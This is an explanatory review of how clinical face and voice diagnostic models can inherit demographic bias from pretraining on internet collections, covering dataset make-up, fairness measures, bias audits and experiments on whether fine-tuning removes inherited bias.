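# Bias that clinical face and voice models inherit from pretraining on internet data

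## How clinical face and voice models are built on internet data

Clinical face and voice models estimate something about a patient's health from a photograph or a recording. Some rank the genetic disorders that could explain an unusual face. Others screen speech for dementia, Parkinson's disease or depression. To build many of these models, developers took a model that someone else had trained on ordinary faces or speech, mostly from the internet, and adapted it with whatever patient data they had.

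Pretraining, the large first round of training, produces an encoder, which turns an image or a recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second, usually far smaller model, called the clinical model, turns the embedding into a diagnosis or a risk score.

Internet collections contain few people from some groups and hardly any sick people. An encoder trained on them may therefore capture some patients' faces and voices less well than others', and the clinical model built on it may make more mistakes for those patients. A difference in performance between groups is an inherited bias if the encoder's pretraining causes it. Many differences have other causes, and it is hard to tell which are inherited.

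### Too few patients to start from nothing

Medical datasets are small. *SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) brings together 12 public datasets of clinical speech. The dementia dataset has 237 people for training, the depression dataset has 163, and the Parkinson's dataset has only 37 people in total. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (Ng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a typical dementia study has tens to hundreds of minutes of audio.

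Photographs are scarce for many genetic disorders, even in a large database. *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval* (Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the GestaltMatcher Database with 15,381 photographs of 11,548 patients. Those patients have 710 different disorders, and 361 of the disorders have six patients or fewer.

A small speech encoder has about 95 million adjustable weights. Training one on a few hundred recordings can produce a model that merely memorises which voices belonged to patients. There are signs that something similar happens in practice. Ng and colleagues report that accuracy fell as datasets got larger among 59 speech classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, although more data should improve learning. They attribute this to test data leaking into training and to a habit of publishing only the models that did well.

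Pretraining reduces the need for patient recordings, because a speech model can learn most of what it needs about speech from other recordings. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) pretrained an encoder on 53,200 hours of audio without transcripts, then trained it to transcribe using ten minutes of labelled speech (48 recordings). Its word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken) was 4.8% on clean test recordings of English audiobooks. Transcribing audiobooks is much easier than diagnosing patients, but clinical teams borrow pretrained encoders because they need less labelled data.

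### One photograph and one recording

To analyze a photograph of a child with an undiagnosed condition, software finds the face, aligns it using five landmarks and crops it to 112 by 112 pixels. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes this procedure and the face recognition method behind the system that Hustinx and colleagues study. The encoder then turns the cropped image into 512 numbers, called an embedding. The system compares faces by how close their embeddings are, and no single number represents a recognizable feature such as wide-set eyes.

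In the clinical step, the system measures the distance from the child's embedding to those of patients with confirmed diagnoses and ranks the disorders by their nearest match. The genetics study *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2*, for example, used GestaltMatcher, which turns each photograph into twelve embeddings of 512 numbers each and compares them using a distance that depends on the angle between embeddings. Researchers grade the rankings by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k suggestions.

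Suppose a 74-year-old spends a minute describing a picture, a common task in dementia assessment. Software converts the recording to 16,000 samples per second. An encoder such as wav2vec 2.0 then produces one vector about every 20 milliseconds, or roughly 3,000 vectors for the minute, each with 768 numbers in the smaller version of the encoder. Bhalla and colleagues average these into a single vector. Their clinical model is one linear layer that multiplies each number in this vector by a learned weight and adds up the products. If the total passes a threshold, the test flags the patient.

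A team can take its embedding from any of an encoder's many layers, and the choice affects what the embedding contains. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *WavLM* that the lower layers of speech encoders are more useful for verifying who is talking, and the upper layers for recognising the words. The clinical model's only input is the embedding, so if the encoder gives two voices the same one, clinical training on top of the encoder cannot separate them.

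### Frozen encoders and fine-tuning

That last limit holds strictly only when the encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the clinical model learns. Bhalla and colleagues froze all 12 encoders they tested. Freezing reduces computation and the risk that the model memorises a small dataset, because training adjusts hundreds or thousands of weights instead of millions. Researchers also freeze encoders to find out what information the embeddings hold, by training a very simple classifier, called a probe, on them.

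The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder's own weights on data for the new task. Hustinx and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ArcFace face models on patients' photographs, then held the encoder fixed. Some methods fall between the two approaches. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models for CLP Speech Classification* (2025) describes a model for detecting cleft lip and palate from speech that adapts an existing encoder using small trainable matrices, called adapters, placed inside it.

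Fine-tuning changes some layers of an encoder more than others. *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (2025) fine-tuned a speech model to transcribe dysarthric speech, which is imprecise because the speaker's muscles are weak or badly coordinated. It then trained classifiers on each layer to detect dysarthria. Classifiers on the earliest layers performed about as well as they had before fine-tuning, because the training signal there was weak and the weights barely changed.

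Fine-tuning does not reliably erase the effect of the pretraining data. In *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied eight fine-tuning recipes to nine pretrained speech encoders. Two of the encoders had the same design and size, but one was pretrained on 960 hours of audiobooks and the other on a much larger set of European Parliament recordings. After the whole network was fine-tuned, the audiobook encoder identified speakers correctly 42% of the time and the parliamentary encoder 91%. When the researchers froze the lower part of each network and fine-tuned the rest, the figures were 83% and 90%. Both encoders scored about 99% under either recipe on a task of recognising what a speaker wanted.

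The effect of pretraining can be large or negligible, depending on the task and the training recipe. These were single training runs on non-clinical tasks, and nobody compared groups of speakers. They give a reason to expect that some clinical models inherit bias, but they don't measure how much.

### What the encoders learn in pretraining

A face recognition encoder learns to identify the person in each image. The largest refined training set that Deng and colleagues used has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each person has a direction in the embedding space, and the encoder should place that person's photographs close to it. ArcFace makes this task harder. If θ is the angle between a photograph's embedding and the correct person's direction, ArcFace scores the photograph on cos(θ + 0.5) instead of cos θ, as though the angle were about 29 degrees larger. To score well, the encoder has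 to place images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart.

Face recognition training rewards an encoder for separating two children with the same syndrome, because they are different people, whereas a geneticist would want them grouped together. Even so, when Sümer, Hellmann and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Meta-Learning for Recognizing Facial Phenotypes of Genetic Disorders*, took a model trained on a large corpus of healthy people and transferred it to patients, it outperformed earlier systems. Much of what the model learned from healthy faces evidently carries over to patients, but it may not carry over equally well for every group.

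Most speech encoders learn without human labels, an approach called self-supervised learning. Training for wav2vec 2.0 hides about half of each recording, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds. For each hidden moment, the model has to pick the true sound unit from a set that also contains 100 decoys. The decoys come from the same recording, so recognising the speaker doesn't help, and the model has to predict which sound fits the surrounding audio.

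In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first used a simple algorithm to sort short slices of audio into 100 clusters by their acoustic properties. They then trained a model to predict the cluster of each hidden slice from the speech around it. For a second round, they built 500 new clusters from the model's internal vectors and trained again. WavLM uses the same method but mixes background noise or a second voice into some recordings, and the model must still predict the clusters of the main speaker.

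wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned from volunteers reading audiobooks aloud. Chen and colleagues thought this a poor match for real conditions and added podcasts, YouTube audio and parliamentary recordings, to reach 94,000 hours.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, which served as labels of a sort (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). An encoder processes the audio in 30-second segments, and a decoder writes out the text. A clinical team can keep the encoder and discard the decoder. Whisper had the best average ranking of the 12 encoders in *SpeechDx*, although none of them did well across all the conditions.

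Early versions of Whisper inserted plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many of the online transcripts in its training data included the speaker's name. The developers fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without names. An error that appears in the output like this is easy to find and correct, but it is harder to notice when an encoder captures some voices only coarsely.

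### Two kinds of bias

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes two problems that are often both called "bias." One is underrepresentation, where a group makes up too little of the training data for the model to learn it well. For example, an encoder trained on few faces of a child's ancestry may produce an embedding that reflects that ancestry more than the subtle features of the child's syndrome. Hustinx and colleagues list underrepresented ancestry, scarce reference cases and poor photographs among the things that make facial diagnosis difficult.

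The other is spurious correlation, a link between a group and a label that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. Suppose a memory clinic records dementia patients, who are mostly women, and healthy volunteers, who are mostly men. A model can do well on these recordings by giving women's voices higher dementia scores. In the community, it will then flag too many healthy women and miss too many men with dementia. Bhalla and colleagues attribute much of the failure of clinical speech models on new data to such shortcuts, which can also rely on differences in microphones and recording conditions.

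Both problems can arise in pretraining and in the clinical data. A group that is scarce on the internet may also be scarce among a clinical team's patients, in which case both datasets would have few examples of it.

### Measuring a gap

Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the test catches more sick people and also flags more healthy ones.

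AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best encoder for dementia detection in *SpeechDx* had an AUC of 0.75, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.59 to 0.89, because the test set had only 46 people. Two groups can also have identical AUCs but very different sensitivities at a shared threshold, if both sick and healthy people in one group score a little lower than their counterparts in the other.

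Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the two fairness standards that fit medical tests most directly. They had loans in mind: people who would repay should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. For a diagnostic test, equality of opportunity means equal sensitivity:

Pr(flagged | sick, group A) = Pr(flagged | sick, group B)

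Equalized odds requires equal specificity as well. Neither standard guarantees a good test. One that flags nobody satisfies both.

Consider 100 sick patients, 80 from group A and 20 from group B.

| | Sick patients | Flagged | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Everyone | 100 | 84 | 16 | 84% |

The overall sensitivity of 84% doesn't show the gap of 30 percentage points between the groups. Counting errors doesn't show it either, because the test misses eight people in each group. If the same test were used at a hospital where half of the sick patients came from group B, its overall sensitivity would drop to 75% without any change in the model. Group B's sensitivity is also uncertain because the sample has only 20 patients. With 12 of them flagged, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

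Some researchers think pretraining causes a gap like this one, because a clinical model cannot recover information that the encoder never learned to capture. Others attribute it to the clinical data, because fine-tuning on well-chosen patients can overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining. A third view is that much of the gap has other causes. An illness may look or sound different from one group to another, doctors may misdiagnose some patients more often and so make their labels less accurate, and some people's recordings may be worse.

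## Who is in the face and voice collections

Whether pretraining could cause such a gap depends first on whose faces and voices the encoder learned from. Researchers know little about this, even for the most widely used collections. Few collections came with labels for race or age, so later teams had to estimate their demographics from names, nationalities or the faces themselves.

### Famous faces from the web

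Face recognition training needs many photographs of each person, and for most people the internet doesn't have them. The makers of these collections so began with a list of celebrities, gathered photographs of each one from the web, and removed pictures of anyone else. For VGGFace, a group at Oxford took the names from the film database IMDb. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) reports that the collection has 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, and that only about 5% of the images are in profile. Its successor, described in *VGGFace2* (2017), has 3.31 million images of 9,131 celebrities, about 363 per person, from Google Image Search.

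CASIA-WebFace contains about 494,000 images of 10,575 celebrities. MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft released in 2016, contains ten million images of 100,000 celebrities. ArcFace's largest refined training set is a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. Glint360K, which merges earlier public collections, is larger still. Each of the 523,051 images in IMDB-WIKI is labeled with an age, so developers use the collection to train encoders that estimate how old someone looks.

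Fame is the main factor determining who appears in these collections. VGGFace2 was designed to include more Chinese and Indian faces than VGGFace, but the VGGFace2 paper acknowledges that the ethnic balance still depends on who is a public figure. *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis* (Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic, 2020) points out that a scraped collection also inherits the biases of the search engine and of whoever wrote the query. Published photographs of celebrities also tend to show adults who are facing the camera and look healthy.

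### Race, sex and age in the face collections

Most of the race shares below come from *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018), whose table gives no counting method. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports a second count for VGGFace2, in which three annotators from different ethnic backgrounds labelled each person by majority vote. The columns use Wang and colleagues' categories, which differ slightly from the annotators'.

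| Collection | People | Caucasian | Asian | Indian | African | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 84.5% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 11.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 74.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 15.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| VGGFace2, by annotators | 9,129 | 76.0% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 6.8% | *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 100,000 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 14.5% | Wang and colleagues |
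| IMDB-WIKI | 20,284 | no figure found | | | | |
| Glint360K | about 360,000 | no figure found | | | | |

In both counts of VGGFace2, about three quarters of the people are white, but the shares of Asian and African faces differ by a factor of two. Some of this difference may come from the categories (the annotators had one for "Caucasian Latin" and one for "African American"), but it still makes the shares for smaller groups rough.

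A small percentage of a very large collection can still be many photographs. If Wang and colleagues' percentages apply to images, VGGFace2 has about 130,000 photographs of Indian faces and MS-Celeb-1M has 260,000, both far more than the number of patient photographs in any clinical database. CASIA-WebFace would have only about 8,000, of perhaps 170 people. An encoder trained on CASIA-WebFace is therefore much more likely to be affected by underrepresentation than one trained on MS-Celeb-1M, although the percentages look similar.

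Wider surveys find the same imbalance. *Algorithmic Discrimination* (Serna, Morales and colleagues, 2019) examined 12 of the most cited face databases and found that people of East Asian ancestry made up 9% of those included. It puts this group at more than 35% of the world's population, which seems high, since the three countries it names (China, Japan and Korea) have about a fifth, but 9% is low even by that measure. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) compared skin colour in eight prominent collections and found that lighter faces made up over 80% in all but two.

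There is less data on sex. VGGFace2's creators counted 59.3% men, and the later annotation gives 62%. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* states that over three quarters of the people in MS-Celeb-1M are female. That looks doubtful, because VGGFace2, a similar collection, is mostly male, and Georgopoulos and colleagues list MS-Celeb-1M as having only identity labels.

Information about age is worse. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) trained its own classifiers to estimate age and race in VGGFace2 and in a cleaned MS-Celeb-1M, because neither had those labels. Such estimates contain errors, and Gong, Liu and Jain (2019) warn in *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation* that a race classifier may work less well for one sex than the other. IMDB-WIKI does have ages, from 0 to 100, but Nagpal, Singh and colleagues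 (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, declined to use it for a study of age because some of the ages are wrong. Wrong ages do most harm at the extremes, where a few mislabelled adults can outnumber the real infants or 95-year-olds.

### Voices from audiobooks, video and parliament

LibriSpeech and the much larger Libri-Light come from LibriVox, a project whose volunteers read books aloud. A contributor needs free time, a microphone and enough confidence to read for hours. LibriSpeech records only its speakers' names and gender, and *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) notes that the collection's makers describe it as balanced. For LibriVox as a whole, an analyst named Weber estimated contributors' gender from their catalogue names in 2021. Leaving out ambiguous names, Weber classed 45.3% as female and 54.7% as male. Slaughter, Greenberg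 and colleagues (2023) report this estimate in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* and say they know of no figures for the accents or speaking styles of LibriVox readers. The estimate also counts people rather than hours of audio, although an encoder trains on far more speech from a volunteer who has read forty books than from one who has read a chapter.

Common Voice, run by Mozilla, asks volunteers to read short sentences into their own devices. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) explains that contributors can choose whether to state their age, gender and accent. Many leave these fields empty. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports that 39% of the 98,579 speakers in version 23 of the English collection have no gender on record or are non-binary or transgender. Slaughter and colleagues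 cite a count of an earlier version in which about 47% of the accent-labelled speech was from the United States and about 16% from England.

VoxCeleb is the voice counterpart of VGGFace, made from clips of YouTube interviews with celebrities. Developers use it to train encoders that tell speakers apart. *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (2023) reports that men make up 55% of the first version and 61% of the second, both of which the makers called balanced. VoxCeleb's labels cover only gender and nationality.

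WavLM's podcast and YouTube audio comes from GigaSpeech, which has 10,000 hours from podcasts, YouTube and audiobooks. No breakdown of GigaSpeech's speakers seems to exist. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a test set of openly licensed English videos, may offer a hint about the YouTube portion, since men and people over 40 appear in it somewhat more often than others. However, that test set includes town meetings and courtrooms, and its tally counts appearances, so one person who appears ten times counts as much as ten people who appear once. WavLM's parliamentary recordings are 24,000 hours from European Parliament events, where most of the speakers are presumably politicians, officials and interpreters.

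Whisper's training set, at 680,000 hours of audio, is the largest of these collections and the one whose speakers we know least about. Radford and colleagues report 117,000 hours of transcribed speech in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English translations. The remaining 438,000 hours or so, 64% of the total, are in English. Relying on audio with online transcripts favours broadcasters, lecturers and others with a reason to publish transcripts. There are no figures for the speakers' age, sex, race or accent.

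| Collection | Where the speech comes from | Sex | Accent or language | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, Libri-Light | Volunteers reading audiobooks | 45.3% female, 54.7% male (all of LibriVox) | English; no accent figures | Contributors' names |
| Common Voice (English) | Volunteers reading sentences | 39% neither recorded as male nor as female | 47% US, 16% England, of labelled speech | Optional self-report |
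| VoxCeleb 1 and 2 | Celebrity interviews on YouTube | 55% and 61% male | Nationality labels | The makers' labels |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts, YouTube, audiobooks | no figure found | English; no accent figures | |
| Whisper's training data | Transcribed audio from the internet | no figure found | About 64% English | The developers' count of hours |

Gender is the one trait that most speech collections document. *Right the docs* (2023) found its distribution in the documentation of Common Voice, LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) audits whether speakers supplied their own gender label or had to choose from a fixed list. Race is missing from all three collections, so *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* compared speech recognition across ethnic groups using Fair-Speech, a separate test set that records ethnicity, socioeconomic status and first language.

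### Patients, children and the very old

If celebrities were a random sample of humanity, VGGFace2 would have about a 37% chance of including anyone with a genetic disorder that affects one person in 20,000, and MS-Celeb-1M would include about five such people among its 100,000. The real numbers are probably lower, because many of the disorders that geneticists diagnose from a face cause severe disability in childhood, and few children with them become celebrities. Balancing a collection perfectly by race would not correct this shortage.

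Any collection of several thousand adults almost certainly includes people with common illnesses such as depression, and some with early Parkinson's disease. But nobody labelled them, so nobody can check how many there are. Speech made slow or slurred by illness is surely rarer, because people who find speaking difficult seldom volunteer to read novels aloud or give television interviews.

Geneticists often examine children, but celebrity collections consist mainly of adults. Even the Cross-Age Celebrity Dataset, which was built to show people at different ages, covers only ages 14 to 62. Nagpal and colleagues had to add photographs from another source to study children. They tested networks pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M, alone or with VGGFace2, and concluded that the networks generalised well overall but that differences between age groups remained a major problem.

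Some collections include many older people. Georgopoulos and colleagues note that a third of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known test set, show people over 60. But the oldest category in these counts is usually very wide. Nagpal and colleagues grouped everyone over 32 together, and the US standards institute, NIST, does the same for everyone from 65 to 99. A memory clinic's typical patient may be 80, but a count of people "over 60" could consist almost entirely of 65-year-olds.

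Altered faces occur in all these groups. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2021) tested two face recognition models on photographs labelled for 47 attributes. Face shape, facial anomalies, hairstyles and accessories all strongly affected accuracy. The researchers compared each result with control groups to rule out unusual test images as the cause. They could explain many of the differences by how much of the face was visible, how much the attribute changed over time, and how far it departed from the norm. The last factor is worrying for geneticists, whose patients come to the clinic because their faces depart from the norm. However, the study measured how well the models recognised individuals, and poor recognition doesn't necessarily mean that a model would miss a syndrome. An encoder could confuse two people with the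 same syndrome because it had captured the features they share.

### The audits outside medicine

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. They sorted the test photographs by sex and skin colour, and the products misclassified darker-skinned women most often. *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* (Singh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes the gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men as huge. But *Gender Shades* tested finished products from the outside, so it couldn't establish whether the errors came from pretraining, later training or the photographs.

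Studies of face recognition tested models closer to the encoders that clinical teams borrow. Serna and colleagues tested two public models pretrained on VGGFace2, using photographs of 24,000 people split equally among six groups. The better model had an error rate of 1.6% for men of European ancestry and 5.1% for East Asian women. The encoder placed two photographs of the same person about equally far apart in both groups, but it placed photographs of different East Asian women too close together. *SensitiveLoss* (Serna, Morales and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to three models and 64,000 people and again found large differences between groups.

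Wang and colleagues tested four commercial services and four research models on pairs of photographs they had chosen to be difficult. The services averaged 90.3% accuracy on Caucasian faces and 81.9% on African faces, which means they made nearly twice as many errors on African faces. One of the research models was an ArcFace encoder pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, so its accuracy can be compared with the make-up of its training data.

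| Group | Share of CASIA-WebFace | Accuracy of the ArcFace encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 84.5% | 92.2% |
| African | 11.3% | 84.9% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 84.0% |
| Indian | 1.6% | 88.0% |

Caucasian faces, the majority group, were recognised most accurately. Indian faces came second although they were the scarcest, ahead of African faces, which were seven times as common. Indian faces may share enough features with Caucasian ones that training on the majority's photographs helped the encoder recognise both, or the difficult pairs of Indian faces may have been easier than those of other groups. Either way, a group's share of the pretraining data is a poor predictor of its error rate. Wang and colleagues found that some groups remained harder to recognise even after training on a race-balanced collection.

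NIST has run the largest tests, and its 2019 report found that most of the algorithms it examined performed unequally across groups. The clearest differences were in the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software accepts as the same person. This rate was higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and very young. The size of the difference depended heavily on the algorithm, and NIST could not detect a difference in false positives for some of the most accurate search systems.

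Seven years later, the problem has shrunk for some developers but has not gone away. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June (Grother, 2026), reports results for a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. For Nigerian women over 65, the rate was one in 72. These comparisons use the same match threshold for everyone, so a border agency that sets it to suit younger Polish men would get a much higher rate of false matches among older Nigerian women.

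The same presentation reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that East Asian faces are not inherently hard to tell apart and that the developer's training data matter. The companies don't publish those data, so this inference is plausible but unconfirmed. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of running results, also names underrepresentation in training data as a possible cause of false matches. It attributes failures to match two photographs of the same person largely to poor photographs, such as an underexposed one of someone with dark skin.

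According to Grother, even good algorithms still make errors with children, injuries, very poor photographs and long gaps in time between photographs. When a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched for people whose reference photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Progress is faster in estimating age from a face. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that differences between groups were falling among the newest age estimation algorithms.

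For voices, *SVEva Fair* (2021) was among the first thorough audits of speaker verification models trained on VoxCeleb. It evaluated them by sex and nationality, and argued that the most realistic test for a voice assistant compares speakers of the same sex and nationality, because people who share a home or office often have both in common. A test that mixes men with women and Americans with Indians is easier, and a model could pass it without distinguishing individuals very well. Slaughter and colleagues, reviewing this and similar work, conclude that some speech systems perform worse for certain groups, but that the affected group varies by system. Racial gaps also appear in speech recognition.

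### Withdrawn collections

MS-Celeb-1M was supposed to contain only celebrities. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) recounts that Microsoft withdrew it because it also included people who merely need an online presence for their work. Copies continued to circulate, and researchers had also drawn other collections from it. One of these, the test set that Wang and colleagues published in 2018, is a standard tool for measuring racial bias in face recognition. VoxCeleb was once free to download but no longer was by 2023. VGGFace2's images were still in research use in 2025.

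Encoders trained on a collection remain usable after it is withdrawn, because their weights are separate files that a clinical team can download and use without seeing the photographs. Hustinx and colleagues built their 2026 system for genetic disorders on pretrained ArcFace models. ArcFace is a training method that developers have applied to both CASIA-WebFace and MS-Celeb-1M, so the name does not identify the training photographs. To find out whether withdrawn photographs were used to train a clinical tool, a hospital would have to ask which pretrained weights the developer started from.

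## The view that unequal performance is set during pretraining

Researchers who blame pretraining for unequal performance claim that skewed data leaves an encoder with poorer features for some groups, and that later training on patient data doesn't fully repair this. The first claim has strong support for faces and weaker support for voices. Whether the second holds depends a good deal on how developers adapt the encoder.

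### How a rare group can lose out

Training adjusts an encoder's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of error averaged over all the training examples:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N) / N

Every example counts equally in the average training loss, so common groups dominate it. CASIA-WebFace is 84.5% Caucasian and 1.6% Indian. If those percentages apply to images, a feature that lowers the loss on every Caucasian face reduces the average about 53 times as much as one that lowers it equally on every Indian face. An encoder has a limited number of weights and describes each face with only 512 numbers, so training favours the features that separate members of common groups. Two people from a rare group may then get similar embeddings, because the encoder has few features that tell them apart.

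An encoder's neglect of a rare group can lessen during pretraining, because examples the encoder gets wrong change its weights more than examples it already gets right. As the errors on other groups shrink, the rare group gains influence. With enough data and training, the encoder may eventually learn that group's features too.

Speech encoders average their loss in the same way, over masked segments of audio. HuBERT further disadvantages rare voices because its training targets are clusters of similar sounds. The clustering algorithm places cluster centres to minimise the average distance to the audio, which favours the sounds of common voices. A child's vowel may lie between two cluster centres or be assigned to the wrong cluster.

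*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an extreme case mathematically, using a simplified network that sorts examples into large and small classes. The network's last layer has one vector per class, and the network picks the class whose vector best matches the example's embedding. When all classes are the same size, the vectors spread out as widely as possible. As the large classes grow, the vectors of the small classes move closer together. At a certain ratio of large to small class size, they merge, and the network can no longer tell the small classes apart. In real networks trained on everyday photographs, with seven large classes and three small ones, the small classes' vectors merged at almost exactly the predicted ratio.

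This result doesn't directly apply to faces, because each class in face recognition is one person, and a person from a rare group may have as many photographs as anyone else. The theory makes crowding plausible, but measurements are needed to show whether it happens.

Serna and colleagues suggest that unequal performance is set during pretraining. They found East Asian women's faces crowded close together in the encoders' representations, and they attribute the weaker results for some groups to the encoders' limited ability to capture the features that distinguish people from groups that are rare in the training data.

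The pattern persists in newer encoders. Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseFace*, measured how crowded the embedding space is around each face. They found the face's 128 nearest neighbours in a reference set of 54,000 people, with equal numbers from four racial groups and both sexes, and averaged the neighbours' embeddings. Each embedding has length 1, so the length r of the average is close to 1 if the neighbours all point the same way and much smaller if they point in unrelated directions. The density is

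κ = r(d − r²) / (1 − r²)

where d is 512, the number of values in an embedding. At first the densities hardly varied, because most faces were nearly at right angles to one another. After the researchers shrank all the angles by a fixed amount, faces of non-Caucasian people tended to have higher densities. The spread of each person's own photographs was about the same in every racial group. The need for this adjustment suggests that the crowding is subtle in good current encoders.

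### Leaving a group out of pretraining

Crowding could have causes other than the training data. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that some researchers assumed that skewed data must produce biased models. The direct test is to change who is in the data and keep everything else the same.

Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained 16 face encoders of the same design with the ArcFace method. They trained 15 of them on different combinations of four racial groups, covering every possible combination, with 7,000 people and about 300,000 images per group. They tested the encoders on the difficult pairs of photographs that Wang and colleagues assembled. The table compares an encoder trained on all four groups with encoders trained on three.

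| Group | Accuracy when all four groups were in training | Accuracy when this group was left out | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.9% | 83.1% | 11.8 |
| Asian | 94.4% | 85.6% | 8.8 |
| Caucasian | 97.0% | 92.1% | 4.9 |
| Indian | 95.5% | 92.1% | 3.4 |

Leaving out a group also shrinks the training set by a quarter, but that explains little of the fall, because no remaining group lost more than 1.3 points. This is good causal evidence that the make-up of the pretraining data affects which faces an encoder handles well.

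The experiment also helps explain why the encoder trained on CASIA-WebFace did better on Indian faces than on African or Asian ones, although Indian faces were the scarcest. An encoder that Kolla and Savadamuthu trained only on Caucasian faces scored 84.3% on Indian faces, 77.7% on Asian faces and 74.5% on African faces. Features learned from Caucasian faces evidently transfer better to Indian faces.

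Having no training images of a group is a harsher condition than having few, though. The sixteenth encoder learned from a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with about five million images, 76.3% of them Caucasian by the usual estimate. It was more accurate for every group than the encoder trained on 1.25 million balanced images, so it would have served an Asian patient better.

The relative gap was wider with the skewed data. The error rate on Asian faces was 3.7 times the rate on Caucasian faces (3.6% against 1.0%), compared with 1.9 times with the balanced data (5.6% against 3.0%). The two collections differ in more than their racial mix, so skew may not account for all of the increase. Balancing the data also did not remove the gap. Kolla and Savadamuthu think that image quality matters too, and the Asian photographs in their training data had the lowest average quality score.

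### Biases that survive later training

Bias from pretraining would matter little to a clinic if fine-tuning on patient data erased it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) deliberately introduced biases into image models, then adapted the models to new tasks to test whether the biases remained.

They begin with a simple linear model. Training updates its weights after each example x:

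new weights = old weights − step size × (prediction − correct answer) × x

In a linear model, every update is a multiple of some training example, so training can change the weights only in directions that the new examples cover. Suppose a team has one recording from each of 163 people, the size of the depression training set in *SpeechDx*, and represents each recording with 768 numbers. The recordings cover at most 163 of the 768 directions, so the weights keep their pretrained values, and any bias in them, in at least 605 directions. Real networks are not linear, so this shows only how a bias could survive.

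In the main experiments, the researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and pretrained a network on the altered collection. The network learned to associate the square with dogs. They then adapted it to other datasets without yellow squares, such as photographs of food, cars or aircraft. To measure the surviving bias, they added the square to images that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

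The researchers adapted the network either by freezing the encoder and training only a new last layer, or by fine-tuning all the weights. The square caused extra errors with both methods, but fewer after full fine-tuning. Marking only a small percentage of the pretraining images was enough to cause these errors, and marking more did not consistently strengthen the bias that remained after adaptation.

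Next they added yellow squares to the new training data at random, so that the square no longer predicted anything. Some of the bias remained when the encoder was frozen, but full fine-tuning removed it.

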